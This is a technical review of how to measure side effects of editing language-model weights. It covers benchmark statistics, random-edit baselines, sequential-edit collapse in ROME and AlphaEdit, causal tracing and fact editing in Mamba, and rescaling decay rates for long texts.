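Accuracy on untargeted benchmarks is the most common evidence that an edit did no harm. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 unrelated questions correctly. If an edit makes 40 of those answers wrong and corrects 30 others, accuracy falls from 70% to 69%.

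With b broken answers, c repaired answers and n questions, the standard error of the change is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

which is 0.84 points here. The 95% interval runs from about −2.6 to +0.6. Since it includes zero, a paper might report no significant loss of accuracy. Yet 70 answers changed from right to wrong or back, 7% of the total, and the model lost nearly 6% of what it used to get right.

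An edit that breaks 10 answers and repairs none also lowers accuracy by 1 point, but its interval is about −1.6 to −0.4, which excludes zero. The usual significance test therefore detects harm from this edit but not from the one that changed 70 answers.

A confidence interval that includes zero doesn't show that the loss is zero. In the first case, a loss of 2.5 points would also fit the data. If 7% of answers change, narrowing the interval to ±1 point takes about 2,700 questions.

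Dutta and colleagues found this pattern in real models after quantization, which stores weights at lower precision. Across six schemes and seven benchmarks, accuracy stayed within 2 points while up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. That count excludes changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised it by 43% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

Random damage to a model can correct some of its wrong answers because models tend to choose wrong answers by a smaller margin of probability, so a small disturbance changes them more easily. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the gap in probability between the top two options on MMLU averaged 0.76 for right answers and 0.43 for wrong ones. One 4-bit quantization scheme changed 5% of the right answers and 13% of the wrong ones, and some of those wrong answers became correct.

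Some answers can change even without an edit. In the low-precision arithmetic that Felicio used, the two leading tokens tied exactly at a median of 1.16% of positions, and at those positions a tiny numerical difference is enough to change which token ranks first. Running the unedited model twice under the same conditions as the edited one shows how much of the change in answers is noise.

### Random edits of equal size

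Another baseline is a random edit of the same size. The usual measure of an edit's size is the Frobenius norm ‖ΔW‖, the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. One draws a random matrix R of the same shape and rank as ΔW, scales it to norm ‖ΔW‖ and adds it to the same weights. Wang and Reid do the equivalent for activations, using three random directions at each edited location, each scaled to the size of the edit there.

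If the random edits also produce the intended effect, the effect is not specific to the chosen direction. If they cause much more collateral damage than the real edit, that is some evidence that the real edit avoids directions the rest of the model uses.

Two edits that change the weights by the same amount can change the activations by different amounts. A fact edit takes its direction k from a real input, which may share components with many other inputs, while a random k barely overlaps with most inputs. The random edit may therefore look harmless because it hardly changes the activations. The comparison is fairer if the edits also produce the same average change in the block's output on ordinary text.

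Random noise is also a weak baseline. Felicio compared compression methods with random weight noise by measuring how far each shifts the gap between the two most likely tokens at a given KL divergence. Every compression method came within about 9% of the noise result, even though these methods are meant to preserve the model's predictions.

### Deciding what counts as unrelated

An edit to one fact should also change the facts that follow from it. If an edit makes Jack Depp the son of Johnny Depp, it should also make Jack the brother of Lily-Rose Depp. Evaluators therefore need to list what should change and what should stay the same before they make the edit. If they decide after seeing the results, they can explain away almost any side effect as an intended consequence, or report only the benchmarks that held steady.

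Most of Felicio's analysis was exploratory, but Felicio registered some predictions before testing eight models on a new collection of code. The ratio between total variation and changed tokens held for all eight. Three predictions about KL had fitted the earlier texts well, but each failed for at least half of the models.

Nearby facts and distant skills need separate tests because either can suffer without the other. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured the damage at each distance x from the target as the average of

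accuracy before − accuracy after

over all topics at that distance. They took distance from the similarity of Wikipedia articles and wrote 352,961 questions around 584 topics related to biological weapons. They then tested eight methods for making Llama3-8B forget such material. Damage was greatest close to the target and shrank with distance. Earlier evaluations of the same methods, using MMLU, had reported minimal loss. Forgetting a whole subject is a more drastic aim than changing one fact, but a general exam could miss local damage from a fact edit in the same way.

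An edit to a state-space model's decay rates could damage recall from earlier in a document without affecting answers to short factual questions. For these edits, the tests of skills far from the edit's target have to include some that depend on memory.

Average benchmark score is especially weak evidence when a method was tuned to raise it. If one benchmark gains 12 points and five others lose 2 each, the average still rises by a third of a point. Tuning can also select settings that scored well by chance. If someone tries 20 settings that have no effect on accuracy, each measured with an independent error of 0.84 points as in the example above, the best will appear to gain about 1.6 points. Testing the chosen setting on new questions removes this bias, but a real gain still shows only that the model improved at what it was tuned for. An edit can produce that gain by changing much of the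 model's other computation. To show that an edit left the rest of the computation unchanged, one must measure how far the edited model is from the original on material not used in tuning.

### Side effects of weight editing in transformers

Most recent evidence comes from methods that treat an MLP matrix W as a lookup table, with an input vector, or key, for each subject and an output vector, or value, for what the model recalls about it. As Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, write it, MEMIT picks the change Δ that minimises

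λ₁ ‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ₂ ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

K₁ and V₁ hold the keys and desired values for the new facts, and K₀ and V₀ hold the same for a sample of existing knowledge. The two λs set the weights on editing and preservation, so MEMIT gives up some preservation for a better edit.

*AlphaEdit* (2024) instead makes preservation a constraint. It multiplies the change Δ by a projection P onto the null space of the sampled keys, which removes every direction those keys use. For any sampled key k₀, ΔPk₀ = 0, so (W + ΔP)k₀ = Wk₀ and the output does not change.

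The guarantee covers only the sampled keys. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) calls the projection approximate because it comes from a finite sample, and cites work showing that the resulting leaks accumulate over successive edits. The protection can also weaken the edit. According to *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026), this happens when the new fact's key lies largely in directions that existing keys use, because the projection removes those directions from the edit.

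Suresh and Hariharan tested how long the protection lasts, applying up to 10,000 AlphaEdit edits. On CounterFact, Llama3-8B scored as follows.

| Edits | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| 2,000 | 99.3% | 93.4% | 69.0% |
| 5,000 | 49.0% | 49.7% | 49.5% |
| 10,000 | 69.4% | 60.8% | 52.9% |

Each score compares two answers, so a model producing noise would get about 50% on all of them, and the scores in the third row resemble that. The partial recovery at 10,000 edits is strange. GPT-J recovered almost completely, from 48% efficacy to 98%, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation.

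Specificity had already fallen by 20 points at 2,000 edits, well before the collapse. On ZsRE, the same model's specificity was 31.9% before editing and 32.9% after 2,000 edits, so a study using only that benchmark would have found no side effects. General abilities lasted longer, but by 10,000 edits Llama3-8B's score on MMLU had fallen from about 0.6 to near 0.1, and its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, had fallen from above 0.8 to below 0.1.

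Liu and colleagues trace this kind of collapse to growth in the edited weights. They prove that after t edits, the worst-case growth is proportional to t for methods that ignore earlier edits and to 1 + log t for methods that protect them. Their own method limits the growth to a fixed amount by in effect recomputing all the edits together from the original weights whenever a new one arrives. In their experiments, methods that ignore earlier edits typically deteriorated within a few hundred edits, and the weights grew as the models got worse. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) also relates lost abilities to the edited matrix drifting from its original values. In *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026), a method that keeps the edited model closer to the original preserved general abilities better. Weight growth correlates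 well with lost abilities, but weight size alone isn't a test of side effects, because the harm also depends on how many inputs the edit affects.

With the method from Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B still had 91.3% efficacy after 10,000 single edits. Between 1,000 and 10,000 edits, its MMLU accuracy fell only from 72.5% to 70.5%, while specificity, which they call locality, fell from 11.3% to 8.8%, a loss of about a fifth. These specificity figures are low partly because the right answer has to be the model's top choice. Liu and colleagues give no figure for the unedited Qwen3-8B, but on Llama 3 their method's specificity was 20.8% after 10,000 edits, close to the best one could expect, since two methods that leave the model's weights untouched scored 21.6%.

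Measured success can fall sharply when an edited model has to write its own answers. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a set of 19,249 ordinary questions and used six editing methods to correct a model's mistakes, one edit at a time. Success averaged about 96% under the usual evaluation, but 38.5% when Llama-2-7b-chat had to write its own answers.

Much of the gap came from two shortcuts in the usual evaluation. At each step, the evaluation feeds the model the correct answer so far, so an early error can't throw off later words. It also cuts the output to the length of the correct answer. With ROME on Llama-3-8b, letting the model stop by itself lowered success from 95% to 48%. One edited model, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, began with the target answer, "April 1st", and continued with "ends at noon on April 2nd".

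Single edits had only minor side effects on unrelated questions in these experiments. After 1,000 successive edits, accuracy on unrelated questions averaged about 21%. That average depended on GRACE, which stores edits outside the model's weights and scored 100% on unrelated questions but corrected only about 2% of the mistakes. ROME and MEMIT scored at or close to zero on both measures.

Suresh and Hariharan found a similar discrepancy. Their probability-based scores for AlphaEdit matched the published ones after 2,000 edits, but the edited models wrote incoherent text. They found a fault in the released text-generation code. Replacing that code largely fixed the unedited models' output but not the edited models'. They couldn't determine whether the editing or some remaining bug caused the incoherence.

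### A checklist for a clean edit

A convincing claim that an edit is clean would need most of the following.

1. Before editing, write down what should change, what should stay the same and how large a loss is acceptable.
2. Show that the edit works in text the model generates freely. An edit that does nothing passes every test of side effects.
3. Run each test on the unedited model as well, twice if numerical noise could matter.
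4. Test nearby facts, including with the edited statement in the prompt.
5. Test distant skills separately and report each one. For a state-space model, include recall from earlier in the text.
6. Count the answers that broke and the answers that were repaired, with an interval for the net change.
7. Measure KL divergence and total variation on unrelated text, and perplexity at the original context length.
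8. Compare the edit with several random edits of equal size in the same parameters.
9. Keep all of this material out of the tuning.
10. If people will apply many edits, repeat the tests after that many.

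## Rewriting single facts in the projection matrices

Sharma and colleagues made the first attempt to rewrite facts in a Mamba model. They used Mamba-2.8b and, for comparison, the similar-sized transformer Pythia-2.8b. First they looked for the layers and components that matter for recalling a fact. Then they edited each of the three large projection matrices at every layer and checked whether the best places to edit matched those layers and components.

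### Tracing a fact through Mamba-2.8b

They located facts with activation patching, also known as causal tracing, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. For example, the model completes the prompt "Michael Jordan professionally played" with "basketball". A clean run on this prompt stores every activation. A corrupted run replaces Jordan with Pelé, so the answer becomes "soccer". A patched run repeats the Pelé prompt but swaps in one activation from the Jordan run. If "basketball" becomes likely again, that activation carried information that distinguishes Jordan from Pelé.

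The indirect effect measures how much of the lost probability the patch restores:

IE = (p_patched − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

Each p is the probability of "basketball" in that run. If p is 0.80 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.50 after the patch, the indirect effect is 0.45/0.75, or 0.6. Earlier work on GPT models corrupted the subject with random noise. Swapping the name instead avoids feeding the model vectors that never occur in ordinary text.

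Patching the residual stream had strong effects in two places, averaged over 400 facts from six relations, such as companies' headquarters and athletes' sports. The late site is the prompt's last token in the late layers, where a patch restores most of the clean run's computation anyway. The early site is the subject's last token in the early and middle layers. The early site is more interesting because the model processes tokens from left to right. Activations at "Jordan" can't depend on the later words "professionally played", so the model has already retrieved something about Jordan before it processes those words.

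Transformers have the same two sites. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* found that in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter transformer, the early site's effect came mainly from the MLPs. Restoring MLP outputs there raised the probability of the right answer by an average of up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the late site.

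Sharma and colleagues looked for a similar split inside the Mamba block. They patched three quantities, ten layers at a time: the readout s from the convolution and recurrent state, the gate g, and the block's output o. The readout had strong effects only at the late site, much like attention. The output had strong effects at both sites. The gate's effects were weak, but larger at the early site. Unlike MLP outputs in Pythia, no component had strong effects at the early site alone.

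In a second experiment, they restored the clean residual vector at one token but held s, g or o at its corrupted values there, which blocks that route. At the subject's last token, blocking any of the three weakened the effect of patches before about layer 27. Blocking o weakened it most, followed by g and then s. The experiment also showed that, up to layer 46, the residual vector had a strong effect only at the subject's last token. After that, the effect at the prompt's last token jumped to 1.0. This shift was less abrupt in Pythia.

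The authors concluded that the output projection W_o has a critical role at the early site, but this experiment can't isolate W_o. The output o is W_o applied to the product of s and g, so blocking o also blocks s and g, and W_o is identical in every run. The authors subtracted the separate effects of s and g from the effect of o and credited the remainder to W_o, but a remainder would appear simply because s and g are multiplied. Suppose both equal 1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the clean run. Restoring either one raises the product from 1 to 2, while restoring both raises it to 4. The separate gains add up to 2 but the joint gain is 3, and the extra 1 comes from the multiplication, not from W_o.

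### How rank-one editing works

ROME, the editing method that Sharma and colleagues adapted, treats a matrix W as a lookup table, or associative memory, that returns the value Wk for a key k. To make the model answer "England" when asked which country Emmanuel Macron is president of, ROME needs a key that stands for Macron, a value that leads to "England", and a change to W that maps the key to the value.

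The key k* is the vector that enters W at the last token of Macron's name. It varies with the preceding text, so the original method averages it over 50 random openings of 2 to 10 tokens. The average still may not cover every phrasing of a question. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which studies models that fill in masked words, points out that an edit fitted to one sentence covers only one key, so rephrased or reversed questions activate it only weakly.

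Next, gradient descent finds the value v*. It searches for an output vector that, if W produced it at Macron's last token, would minimise

−log P("England") + KL

The first term rewards the new answer. The second is the KL divergence between the new and original predictions after "Emmanuel Macron is a", which discourages changes to how the model represents Macron in general. No weights have changed at this point.

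The last step finds a matrix D to add to W so that (W + D)k* = v*. Many matrices would work. For W_o in Mamba-2.8b, D has about 13 million entries and has to satisfy only 2,560 equations. ROME uses this freedom to disturb other keys as little as possible. Let K be a matrix whose columns are keys from ordinary text, and let r = v* − Wk* be the change that the edit must make to Macron's value. The problem is then to

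minimise ‖DK‖² subject to Dk* = r

With a vector of Lagrange multipliers Λ, setting the derivative to zero gives DC = Λk*ᵀ, where C = KKᵀ. Multiplying by the inverse of C gives D = Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ. This is a column times a row, which is why the edit has rank one. The constraint then fixes Λ, and the result is

D = r (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The GPT paper derives the same formula by assuming that W is already the best least-squares fit to its stored keys and values. Minimising the disturbance directly doesn't require that assumption. ROME estimates C once from a sample of Wikipedia text and reuses it for every edit to W.

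For any other key k, the edit changes the output by r multiplied by

f(k) = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Macron's own key has f = 1, and a key that the edit does not affect has f = 0. As with any rank-one edit, the collateral change depends on the overlap between keys, but here C reweights the directions before the overlap is computed.

### Overlapping keys in two dimensions

Suppose each key has only two numbers. Macron's key is (1, 0), Joe Biden's is (0.6, 0.8) and the Eiffel Tower's is (0, 1). The table shows f for each key under three versions of the update. The first version leaves out C, and the other two calculate C from different mixes of the Biden and Eiffel Tower keys.

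| Key | No weighting by C | Biden and the tower equally common | Biden 100 times as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macron | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Biden | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| Eiffel Tower | 0 | −0.29 | −0.74 |

Without C, Biden's output moves by 60% of the change meant for Macron, and the tower's output does not move. Weighting the Biden and tower keys equally lowers the total squared disturbance from 0.36 to 0.22, but part of it now falls on the tower. If Biden is much more common in the sample, the update leaves Biden's output almost unchanged but moves the tower's a long way in the direction opposite to Macron's change. ROME minimises total disturbance over the sampled text, so it can change the output for a rarely mentioned subject more in order to change the output for a common one less.

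Two dimensions can't hold three independent keys, so some collateral change is unavoidable here. Real models have many more dimensions. In Mamba-2.8b, inputs to W_o have 5,120, and inputs to the other two projections have 2,560. But a model also stores facts about many subjects, and the keys of two presidents probably overlap more than those of a president and a tower. The specificity test therefore uses neighbouring subjects.

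### Editing 2,000 facts in three matrices

Sharma and colleagues used ROME to make the first 2,000 CounterFact edits, targeting W_a (which feeds the channels), W_g (which feeds the gate) and W_o (the output projection) separately across the layers. They scored the edits on the usual measures of efficacy, generalisation and specificity.

| Edited matrix | Where edits worked | Where they failed |
|---|---|---|
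| W_a | A range of early to middle layers | Poor generalisation in early layers |
| W_g | Early and middle layers, with gaps | Sudden drops in efficacy and generalisation at some middle layers; lower generalisation and overall score after about layer 43 |
| W_o | A range of early to middle layers, with the best overall results | Lower generalisation and overall score after about layer 43 |

The paper presents the scores as curves, not a table, so its comparison with Pythia also relies mainly on the curves' shapes. Both models accept edits over a range of layers, and the authors describe generalisation and specificity with W_o as good, similar to what ROME achieves in transformers. They call W_o's specificity "competitive" with that of the other two matrices, so its advantage came mostly from generalisation. Their project page differs slightly from the paper. It gives low specificity, rather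 than low generalisation, as the problem with early edits to W_a, and it describes W_g as unpredictable after layer 30.

Published results for GPT-2 XL give an idea of what a good score looks like. Over 7,500 single edits, ROME had 100% efficacy, 96.4% generalisation and 75.4% specificity, compared with 78.1% specificity for the unedited model. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also had 100% efficacy, but only 40.4% specificity. These figures don't measure the losses in Mamba.

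The paper attributes W_o's better results to its strong causal effect at the subject's last token and to the division of roles between earlier and later layers. The block's arithmetic suggests a simpler reason. The output of W_o goes straight into the residual stream, so an edit there can add any vector, while an edit to W_g can only rescale what the channels already contain. If a channel's readout is close to zero at Macron's last token, changing its gate does almost nothing. The gate also passes through SiLU, which never falls below about −0.28, so an edit to W_g can't reverse a large positive contribution at full strength.

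W_a is difficult to edit for a different reason. An edit there also changes B, C and the step sizes, so the value that ROME optimises has many effects, some of which last into later tokens. W_o may also benefit from having more input dimensions, which leave more room to separate keys. The sweep doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but comparing the overlap between neighbouring subjects' keys at each matrix could test the last one.

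### How facts move between tokens

The drop after layer 43 makes sense if the model has by then moved information about the subject to later tokens. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 700 facts. They replaced the output vector of W_a at chosen tokens with an average computed from 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, over ten layers at a time. This prevents those tokens from passing information to any later token through the convolution or recurrent state.

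Blocking the subject hurt recall at the very first layers, where the model has to combine the pieces of a name, and again at layers 43–48, where the subject's information apparently moves towards the end of the prompt. An edit at the subject's last token after those layers changes a vector that later tokens hardly use. Blocking only the subject's last token hurt most around layers 20 and 21, which suggests that the model needs to have recognised the whole name by then. Blocking the words that express the relation, such as "professionally played", in the early-middle layers lowered the right answer's probability by up to 50%.

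Because this method cuts a token off from every later token, it can't show which later token depended on the information. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) cut individual connections instead. The attention-like form of the state update has a weight for every pair of tokens, and they set that weight to zero for chosen pairs, usually across nine layers at once. They tested this on 672 CounterFact facts that all the compared models answered correctly.

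In Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and GPT-2, blocking information from the subject to the last token in the late-middle layers made the right answer much less likely. The sensitive layers in the Mamba models were at roughly 70% of the model's depth, consistent with layers 43–48 of 64. Llama 3 and Mistral, two newer transformer families, showed the same pattern. These results support the handover that Sharma and colleagues found and extend it to Mamba-2.

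The two studies seem to disagree about when the relation words matter in Mamba, but both results would follow if Mamba first combines these words and only later sends the result to the last token. Endy and colleagues found that Mamba's last token depends on the relation words only in later layers, whereas GPT-2's depends on them early. Sharma and colleagues found early effects in Mamba, but their method also stopped relation words from passing information to one another.

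Neither method fully blocks a token's information, because the convolution lets a neighbouring token carry it forward. When Sharma and colleagues removed only a token's direct contribution through the recurrent state, Mamba-2.8b could often still use information from that token. Endy and colleagues still found clear effects, though the leak may have led them to underestimate their size.

In Mamba-1, they found that stopping the last token from using its own contribution to the state in the final layers raised the right answer's probability to nearly 1, however low it had been. This looks nothing like normal information flow. They traced the jump to the last layer but did not explain it. Until someone does, a rise in the right answer's probability after a knockout is poor evidence that the removed connection was suppressing a fact.

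A connection can also be large without mattering much to the answer. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) found that in Falcon-Mamba-7B, the first token receives more of this attention-like weight than any other token, and that this effect grows in deeper layers. But Endy and colleagues found no strong dependence on the first token in the Mamba models they tested, including Falcon-Mamba.

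Endy and colleagues also divided each layer's channels by how quickly their decay parameters make them lose information. Cutting the subject's connections through the slowest third had nearly the same effect as cutting them through all channels, while cutting them through the fastest third had little effect. The slow channels therefore seem to carry facts about a subject to the end of even a short prompt, so editing their decay rates for long documents could also affect factual recall. The split ignores the step size, and Endy and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational.

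Once the model has gathered facts about a subject, it must pick out the one the prompt asks for. Sharma and colleagues tested whether the linear formula βJs + b could replace the model's computation of the answer from the subject's vector s. J is the average derivative over five examples of a relation, b is an average offset and β is a scaling factor. The formula retrieved more than half of the facts for 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and 11 of 26 in Pythia. It did badly when a relation had many possible answers. Where the formula fails, it is harder to predict what else will change when an edit adds to the subject's vector.

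### Finding a fact and choosing where to edit it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether it helps to edit a fact where the model stores it, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, they compared the causal-tracing effect at a layer with the success of a ROME edit there. Success was the rise in the new answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

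The correlation between the tracing result and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and near zero at most other layers. The layer ROME edited explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

The 94.7% is weaker evidence than it seems, because average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Much of the variation probably came from failures at that layer, which left little for tracing to explain. But the conclusion also held for other measures of success, a second model, a second dataset and a different localisation method. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and making the model give the right answer despite a noisy subject, which is the task closest to causal tracing. Across all the tasks and editing methods, tracing explained at most another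 3.2% of the variation.

An edit can work at a layer where tracing doesn't find the fact. Hase and colleagues suggest this is because a transformer builds up information about a subject over many layers, so a strong enough change at one layer can override what the others contribute. On this view, tracing finds where the model normally carries a fact, which may differ from where a new vector can override it.

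The GPT paper found a close match between tracing and editing on average, with middle layers showing strong tracing effects and also giving good edits. That doesn't imply that a fact with its strongest tracing effect at layer 18 is easiest to edit there. The Mamba comparison also uses averages. Sharma and colleagues cite Hase and colleagues as a reason for sweeping across the matrices, but they don't report a fact-by-fact test.

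In their averages, tracing correctly suggested the subject's last token as a place to edit and roughly predicted the layer after which edits deteriorate, but it was a worse guide to which matrix to edit. The gate's effects tended to be stronger at the early site, which made W_g look like the closest counterpart to a transformer's MLP, but W_g was unreliable in the middle layers. The stronger effect of o did point to W_o, though o includes everything that passes through the other two matrices. In Mamba, tracing seems useful for ruling out late layers, but it can't replace a sweep over the remaining ones.

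Sharma and colleagues speculated that training a model to predict text from left to right causes it to recall facts at the end of a subject's name. Masked diffusion models are a good test of this because they fill in hidden words using text on both sides. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* found the same early and late sites in them, though the peak at the early site was weaker. Left-to-right training therefore doesn't seem to be necessary for the pattern, although it may sharpen it. But one of the diffusion models, Dream, started from the weights of Qwen, a left-to-right model, and could have inherited the pattern.

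### Repeated edits, general ability and newer models

Sharma and colleagues evaluated ROME for changing one fact at a time. They didn't report perplexity, accuracy on general benchmarks, recall from earlier in a long text, or the quality of an edited model's text. Their specificity test covers neighbouring facts in short prompts. An edit to W_a could pass this test and still change what the model retains from a document that mentions Macron, because W_a determines the input to the recurrent state.

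Text generated by edited transformers has revealed problems that the basic scores missed. In the GPT paper, 15 volunteers compared text from models with 50 different edits. They rated ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact 1.8 times as often as text from a constrained form of fine-tuning, but found it somewhat less fluent. Edits also work in only one direction. Changing what the model says about the Space Needle doesn't change its answer to a question about Seattle's most famous landmark, so changing that answer takes a second edit.

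Repeated editing is a larger worry. *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (2025) describes ROME as more precise than two newer methods for a single fact, but unsuitable for batches because it requires each new value to be reproduced exactly. According to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), the original ROME broke down within 100 successive edits, while a corrected version, r-ROME, lasted through 5,000. *EvoEdit* (2025) compared editors on GPT-2 XL and found that ROME's efficacy, generalisation and specificity were all between 51% and 55%, close to chance, while AlphaEdit scored 99.5%, 94.0% and 66.4%. ROME uses the same rank-one formula in Mamba, so there is little reason to expect Mamba to tolerate a long series of these edits better. It should be possible to adapt methods such as AlphaEdit to W_o, since they also need only a matrix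 and a sample of its inputs.

No later published study appears to rewrite or remove stored facts in the state-space blocks of Mamba-2 or a hybrid model, or in RWKV, another family of recurrent language models. Endy and colleagues suggest using their knockouts to choose where to edit, but they don't try it. Their results make W_o a reasonable first candidate in Mamba-2, though Mamba-2 may not work like the original Mamba. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu suspect that Mamba-2 learns from examples in its prompt by a different mechanism from the one they found in Mamba and transformers.

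Hybrids have more places to edit, often including MLPs. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) tested MEMIT on Qwen-3.5 and two other models. But MEMIT rewrites MLP matrices, so such a test does not measure the effect of editing recurrent layers, even if the model has them.

*Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that recurrent layers in hybrids help build the query that attention uses to retrieve information. In four hybrids, *The Key Handoff* (2026) replaced the memory of the recurrent layers after the last attention layer, and the answer shifted towards the location stored in the new memory. That location came from the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show where a hybrid stores facts from training. But it suggests that anyone who edits such a fact in an MLP should also test prompts that state the old or the new version, because the recurrent layers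 can supply an answer from the prompt.

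## Rescaling decay rates and step sizes

The original Mamba models were trained on texts of about 2,000 tokens. They can process longer texts, but their predictions soon get worse. In *MambaExtend*, Azizi, Kundu and colleagues (2025) tested Mamba-1.4b on the Pile, the text collection it was trained on. Its perplexity rose from 4.34 at 2,000 tokens to 14.4 at 16,000, 260 at 32,000 and 6,304 at 64,000.

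Two groups have tried to fix this by multiplying A or Δ by a constant in each layer and leaving the other weights unchanged. Short texts are the most obvious place to look for side effects, because the constants affect them too.

### Why long texts cause trouble

One explanation is that the model forgets too much. A token fades with the sum of the step sizes after it, which is larger in longer texts. Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues (2024) found in *DeciMamba* that in most layers of Mamba-130m this sum grows in proportion to length, which does little harm because those layers work on nearby text. In layers 16 and 17, which reach furthest back, the sum starts small and then grows much faster, so the start of a long text fades before the model reaches the end. Ye, Xia and colleagues (2025) found a similar division between channels in *LongMamba*. Some channels cover only nearby tokens, while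 "global" channels cover the whole training length but do not extend to 16,000 tokens.

Forgetting explains why a model can't retrieve a detail from the start of a long document, but not why its perplexity would be in the thousands. A model that had only forgotten everything older than 2,000 tokens should predict about as well as it does on a 2,000-token text.

Lu and colleagues point to the size of the recurrent state instead. In Mamba2-1.3b, they measured the state's norm (its length as a vector) on PG19, a collection of old books. The largest norm was 161 at 2,000 tokens, 166 at 4,000, 876 at 8,000 and 1,243 at 64,000. Perplexity also made its first big jump between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, from 10.5 to 25.5. After 16,000 tokens, the norm levelled off while perplexity kept climbing, so the state's size can't be the whole explanation either.

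### Fitting a factor for each layer

MambaExtend replaces the step size Δ in layer i with s_i Δ. Azizi and colleagues first tried a single factor for all layers of Mamba-1.4b. The best one cut perplexity at 32,000 tokens from about 268 to 23.5, still far above the level at 2,000 tokens. They therefore gave each layer its own factor, which means 24 new numbers for Mamba-130m and 48 for Mamba-1.4b. The fitting procedure is short:

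1. Freeze the model's weights and set each factor to a random value between 0 and 1.
2. Take 20 calibration samples of the length the model needs to handle.
3. Raise or lower each factor by 0.1 at random, and measure the loss L⁺ on the samples. Reverse all the changes and measure L⁻.
4. Subtract 0.001 × (L⁺ − L⁻) / (0.2 δ) from each factor, where δ is +1 or −1 depending on which way that factor moved first.
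5. Reset any factor below 0.001 to 0.001, and repeat steps 3 to 5 for 50 rounds.

The method needs no back-propagation, so it uses little memory. Azizi and colleagues call it training-free, although it fits parameters to data. If the two losses differ by 1, each factor moves by only 0.005, so 50 such rounds shift it by at most 0.25. The final factors may therefore depend a lot on the random start.

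On the Pile, the fitted factors lowered Mamba-1.4b's perplexity at 64,000 tokens from 6,304 to 6.93. Its average score on seven tasks from LongBench, a benchmark of long documents, rose from 12.9 to 18.9 after calibration on ten examples from each task.

Scaling each channel separately worked much better than scaling whole layers for finding a five-digit passkey hidden in a long text. Mamba-130m found 22.8% of the passkeys with one factor per layer and 91.4% with one per channel, or about 36,800 factors fitted by back-propagation. With the same approach, Mamba-1.4b found 80.0%, compared with 82.8% after fine-tuning all its weights. The test covers 35 combinations of length and position, so this 2.8-point gap amounts to one combination.

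Lu and colleagues use the same procedure but apply the factors to A. In the released code, scaling Δ by s turns the update into exp(sΔA) h + sΔBx. Multiplying A and the rows of `x_proj` that produce B by s gives exactly the same result, so both methods are parameter interventions. As the one-channel calculation showed, the two methods change fading equally but affect new writes and the size of the state differently.

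Lu and colleagues refer to scaling A in their text but log(A) in their figures, so it is not entirely clear which they scaled. Multiplying A by 0.5 halves every decay rate, whereas multiplying log(A) by 0.5 replaces each rate with its square root, so a rate of 16 becomes 4, a rate of 1 stays the same and a rate of 0.04 rises to 0.2. Only scaling log(A) matches their stated aim of slowing the fastest-fading entries and speeding up the slowest, because multiplying A by a single factor moves all the rates in a layer in the same direction.

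### The state-norm theorem

The case for A rests on a theorem about how large the state becomes in an endless text. Let λ be the fraction of a state entry that survives each token. The theorem assumes that λ never changes from token to token, that the entries' values of λ are spread evenly between λ_min and λ_max, and that the inputs and B are random, with each input independent of the last. Lu and colleagues then give the expected squared norm as

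E‖h_∞‖² = E‖Bx‖² × log((1 − λ_min²) / (1 − λ_max²)) / (2(λ_max − λ_min))

The squared size of the state settles at a multiple of the squared size of what one token adds to it, and the multiple depends only on the survival fractions. The authors conclude that the state explodes when λ is near 1 and vanishes when λ is near 0, and that both hurt the model's performance on long texts.

The proof starts from a single entry. A write made k tokens ago contributes λ^(2k) to the squared size, and these contributions add up to 1/(1 − λ²). Averaging over λ should then give the multiple, but the published proof gets this integral wrong. The correct multiple is

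log((1 + λ_max)(1 − λ_min) / ((1 − λ_max)(1 + λ_min))) / (2(λ_max − λ_min))

For survival fractions between 0 and 0.9, the published formula gives 0.92 and the corrected one gives 1.64. A value below 1 is impossible because the newest write alone contributes 1. Under the corrected formula, the value still explodes when survival fractions are near 1, but it no longer vanishes when they are near 0, where the state equals the latest write. An appendix contains a valid proof of a version for any spread of λ, but also repeats the mistaken conclusion about values near 0.

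For a text of t tokens, the multiple for one entry is (1 − λ^(2t))/(1 − λ²). With λ = 0.99, it stops growing within a few hundred tokens. With λ = 0.9999, it is about 1,700 after 2,048 tokens and 5,000 after 64,000. Entries with a memory longer than the training texts can therefore reach sizes that never occurred in training.

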